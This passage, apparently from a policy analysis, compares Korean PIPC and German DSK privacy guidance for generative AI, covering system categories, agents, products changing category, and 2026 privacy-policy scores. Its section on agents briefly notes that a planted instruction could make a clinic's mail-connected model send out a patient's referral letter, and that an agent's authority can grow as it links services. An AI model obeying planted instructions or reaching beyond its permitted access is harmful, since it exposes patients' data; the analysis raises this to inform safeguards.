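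Each scheme misses cases that the other catches. Under the scheme that sorts systems by use, a clerk who summarises citizens' complaints in a consumer chat app is assisting simple work, which gets the lightest safeguards, although the complaints end up in a chat company's archive. Under the scheme that sorts them by how they are run, an isolated program that decides who gets housing is on the same route as one that corrects spelling. An organisation that applied both guides would notice both problems.

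The July guide defines its middle type partly by architecture. A system falls into this type when it is connected to databases, and the PIPC advises institutions to check their legal basis before linking a system to a database outside the organisation. If an office connects its summariser to tax and health records, the extra safeguards apply because of what the system can now read, even if the clerk keeps asking it for summaries.

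### Germany's closed and open systems

Germany's data protection authorities made a simpler distinction, between closed and open systems, a year before the Korean guidelines. DSK's *Künstliche Intelligenz und Datenschutz* (2024) gives companies and public bodies guidance on using AI lawfully and concentrates on large language models. A closed system processes data in a separate environment, and the organisation controls what goes in and comes out. An open system is typically a cloud service for an unlimited group of users, in which inputs may leave the organisation's control and the provider may reuse them. The authorities prefer closed systems.

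That distinction tracks the risk more closely than the Korean routes do, because it depends on what happens to the data, not on where the model came from. It separates the consumer app from the isolated server, but it has only two categories, and many business systems fall between them.

| How the clinic runs the model | Korean route | German category | Where the patient's note can end up |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
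| Local, no connections | Off-the-shelf | Closed | The clinic |
| Local, with mail and web search | Off-the-shelf | Doubtful | The clinic, and any site or address the agent contacts |
| API with ZDR, no tools | LLM as a service | Arguably closed | The provider, while it answers |
| API with ZDR, mail agent | LLM as a service | Doubtful | The provider, while it answers, and any address the agent writes to |
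| Consumer chat app | LLM as a service | Open | The chat company, which stores it |

The German authorities have since published two more papers. One, from June 2025, recommends technical measures for developing and running AI systems. DSK says it does not cover organisations that build someone else's model into their own system or connect to it through an interface. Most small organisations use AI in these ways. The other paper is about systems that look up documents before answering, and in it DSK tells organisations to assess each processing step case by case and keep their safeguards up to date. Case-by-case assessment is more accurate than a label, but it gives a small clinic much less help in choosing a product.

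### Agents

The 2025 guidelines mention agents as a risk to consider during training and development, and they call for extra care when a system connects to outside APIs or databases. But they have no separate route for agents. If the clinic gives its local model access to mail and the web, the model stays on the off-the-shelf route, and the advice specific to that route is still to check the training data and install fixes. Neither step would stop a planted instruction from making the model send out a referral letter.

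The main weakness of a fixed category is that the organisation chooses a route once, while the agent's reach changes with every new connection. The PIPC recognised this problem within months. In early 2026 it formed a council of officials and outside experts and said it would shift its focus from data collection and training to "compound risks in service flows", according to Digital Today. In March it warned that an agent's authority could grow unintentionally as the agent links several services, according to MLex's *South Korean regulator explores privacy risks from emerging agentic AI systems* (2026).

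The council interviewed 15 organisations in Korea and abroad that develop or use AI, and Kim Byoung-pil, a professor at the university KAIST, presented the results in September. The Korean journalist 최 (2026) gives the figures in *AI가 '알아서' 일하는 에이전틱 AI 시대⋯"정보 승인·책임 기준 세워야*. Organisations could name several points where they found the law unclear.

| Unclear point | Organisations out of 15 |
| --- | --- |
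| Which party has which legal role, and who is responsible | 8 |
| How much of a user's authority an agent may take over | 7 |
| For what purposes they may use information that the AI creates or combines | 6 |
| How long to keep conversation records and long-term memory | 6 |

The three routes were supposed to clarify who is responsible for what, but about half of the fifteen organisations still could not tell when a model developer, a service company and an outside tool supplier all had a part in one task. Fifteen organisations are too few to represent an industry.

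Most organisations kept a person in charge of the final step when an agent would make a payment, change personal data, send something outside the organisation or alter permissions. That safeguard is limited, since few paid testers refused a dangerous request in Anthropic's study of approvals. Some organisations had a stronger design, in which a separate permission system that the model cannot influence controls whether the agent may open or export personal data.

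The journalist 방 (2026) reports in *AI에이전트 시대, 프라이버시보호는?* that the organisations wanted the PIPC's planned guide on agents to be technology-neutral and based on risk. Kim also opposed uniform rules and wanted the guide to vary with an agent's autonomy and risk. The guide can meet all these wishes if "neutral" means favouring no product or hosting method, but not if it means ignoring what an agent can access, because that determines much of the risk.

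The PIPC planned to issue standards for agents by June 2026 but later postponed them to the end of the year. In December its chair, Song Kyung-hee, said the guide would come out that month. She wants agents to access only the data they need for a task, and warned that accessing more could amount to collecting data beyond what people had consented to. She also admitted that it is unclear how existing law applies to some questions about agents (안, 2026, *송경희 개보위원장 "AI 에이전트, 최소한의 개인정보에만 접근해야"*).

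### When a product changes category

Software can change category without its users noticing. Suppose a note-taking app summarises notes on the phone, and an update starts sending the long ones to a larger model on the company's servers. A user who writes ten notes a day, one of them long, would then send the company about 30 notes a month, probably the most revealing ones, by pressing the same button as before.

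Under the April guidance, the company would now need a privacy policy if it stores any of those notes. It must also give notice of changes that significantly affect people's rights, either beforehand or immediately when they happen. Immediate notice is too late here, because the phone may send the first note before the user has read the notice, and nobody can undo that. A better rule would require the app to ask before the first note leaves the phone and to keep working on the device if the user refuses.

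Organisations have the same problem with their suppliers. The earlier risk-management model recommends repeating the assessment regularly, because technology and uses change. A clinic that did this once a year could go months without noticing that a supplier had moved a function to the cloud. The clinic would do better to require the supplier to announce such changes in advance, and to repeat the assessment each time.

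A seller can also claim a category that its product does not belong in, and all three labels give it a reason to. "On-device" can spare a company the duty to write a policy, "no retention" attracts customers with sensitive data, and "closed" matches what the German authorities prefer. Even an accurate label can mislead, as "zero data retention" can when the customer keeps the log. Terms like "business" are also imprecise, since the New York order treated OpenAI's Team and Enterprise plans differently.

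"On-device" is the easiest of the three to check. An inspector can switch off a phone's connection and see whether the feature still works, then reconnect the phone and record what the app sends. But the result holds only for that version on that day. A company can build an app that changes its behavior when a server sends it a new setting, so the inspector would have to repeat the test unannounced.

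Checking a claim that no data is retained requires contracts, internal records and the company's cooperation. The PIPC has limited capacity for such checks. In the first ten months of 2026 it received more than twice as many data breach reports as in all of 2025, and it plans to add investigators early in 2027. A seller who makes a false claim is therefore unlikely to be inspected unless something else goes wrong first.

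The line between downloading a model and developing one is also vague. According to Asia Business Daily, some of the businesses the guidelines are meant for fine-tune open-source models, or train them further on new data. A clinic that did this with its referral letters would risk the model memorizing patients' information, much as a developer does. Removing registration and card numbers first, as the PIPC advises, would leave the diagnoses in. The clinic should take on a developer's duties for those letters, however it classifies its use of the model.

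### Evidence of an effect so far

The best evidence comes from the PIPC's scores for companies' privacy policies, which it announced on 4 March 2026 at a meeting with 11 companies, including Google, Meta, OpenAI and the Korean firm Naver. The assessment covered seven sectors, from connected cars to health apps. Generative AI scored lowest for readability and accessibility and below average for appropriateness, according to Asia Business Daily's *Generative AI Privacy Policies Found Lacking* (2026).

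| Measure | Generative AI services | Korean companies | Foreign companies |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Appropriateness | 36.6 | 44.6 | 28.3 |
| Readability | 12.5 | 14.3 | 10.8 |
| Accessibility | 11.2 | 13.4 | 9.0 |

Some services described the data they handled in very broad terms, were vague about how long they kept it, or named the recipients only as "partners". A clinic reading such a policy could not tell whether the service followed the PIPC's advice on retention. Foreign companies may have lost points for reasons that matter less to privacy, such as offering guidance on people's rights only in English, though this may matter more to Korean patients who cannot read it.

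These scores do not show whether the August 2025 guidelines worked. The year before, the PIPC assessed other sectors, such as big technology companies and online shopping, so there is no earlier score for generative AI. The average across sectors rose from 57.9 to 71, but the two averages cover different companies. The assessment also concerns what companies write, so a company could raise its score by describing a 30-day log more clearly without shortening it.

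The scores influenced the PIPC's later work. At the meeting, it promised to revise its guidance on privacy policies, and it did so in April, with the appendix on generative AI. In May it published a guide for users on eight common worries, including training on prompts, how long companies keep deleted chats, entering workplace data and links to outside services, according to MLex's *South Korean privacy regulator issues generative AI user-data guide* (2026). That guide could reach the doctor who pastes a note into a personal account, while advice to organisations on choosing an API might not.

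In 2027 the PIPC will reassess the companies that need to improve, which will allow the first real comparison. The comparison would be more informative if inspectors also tried the invented-patient test on a few of the services after the stated retention period.
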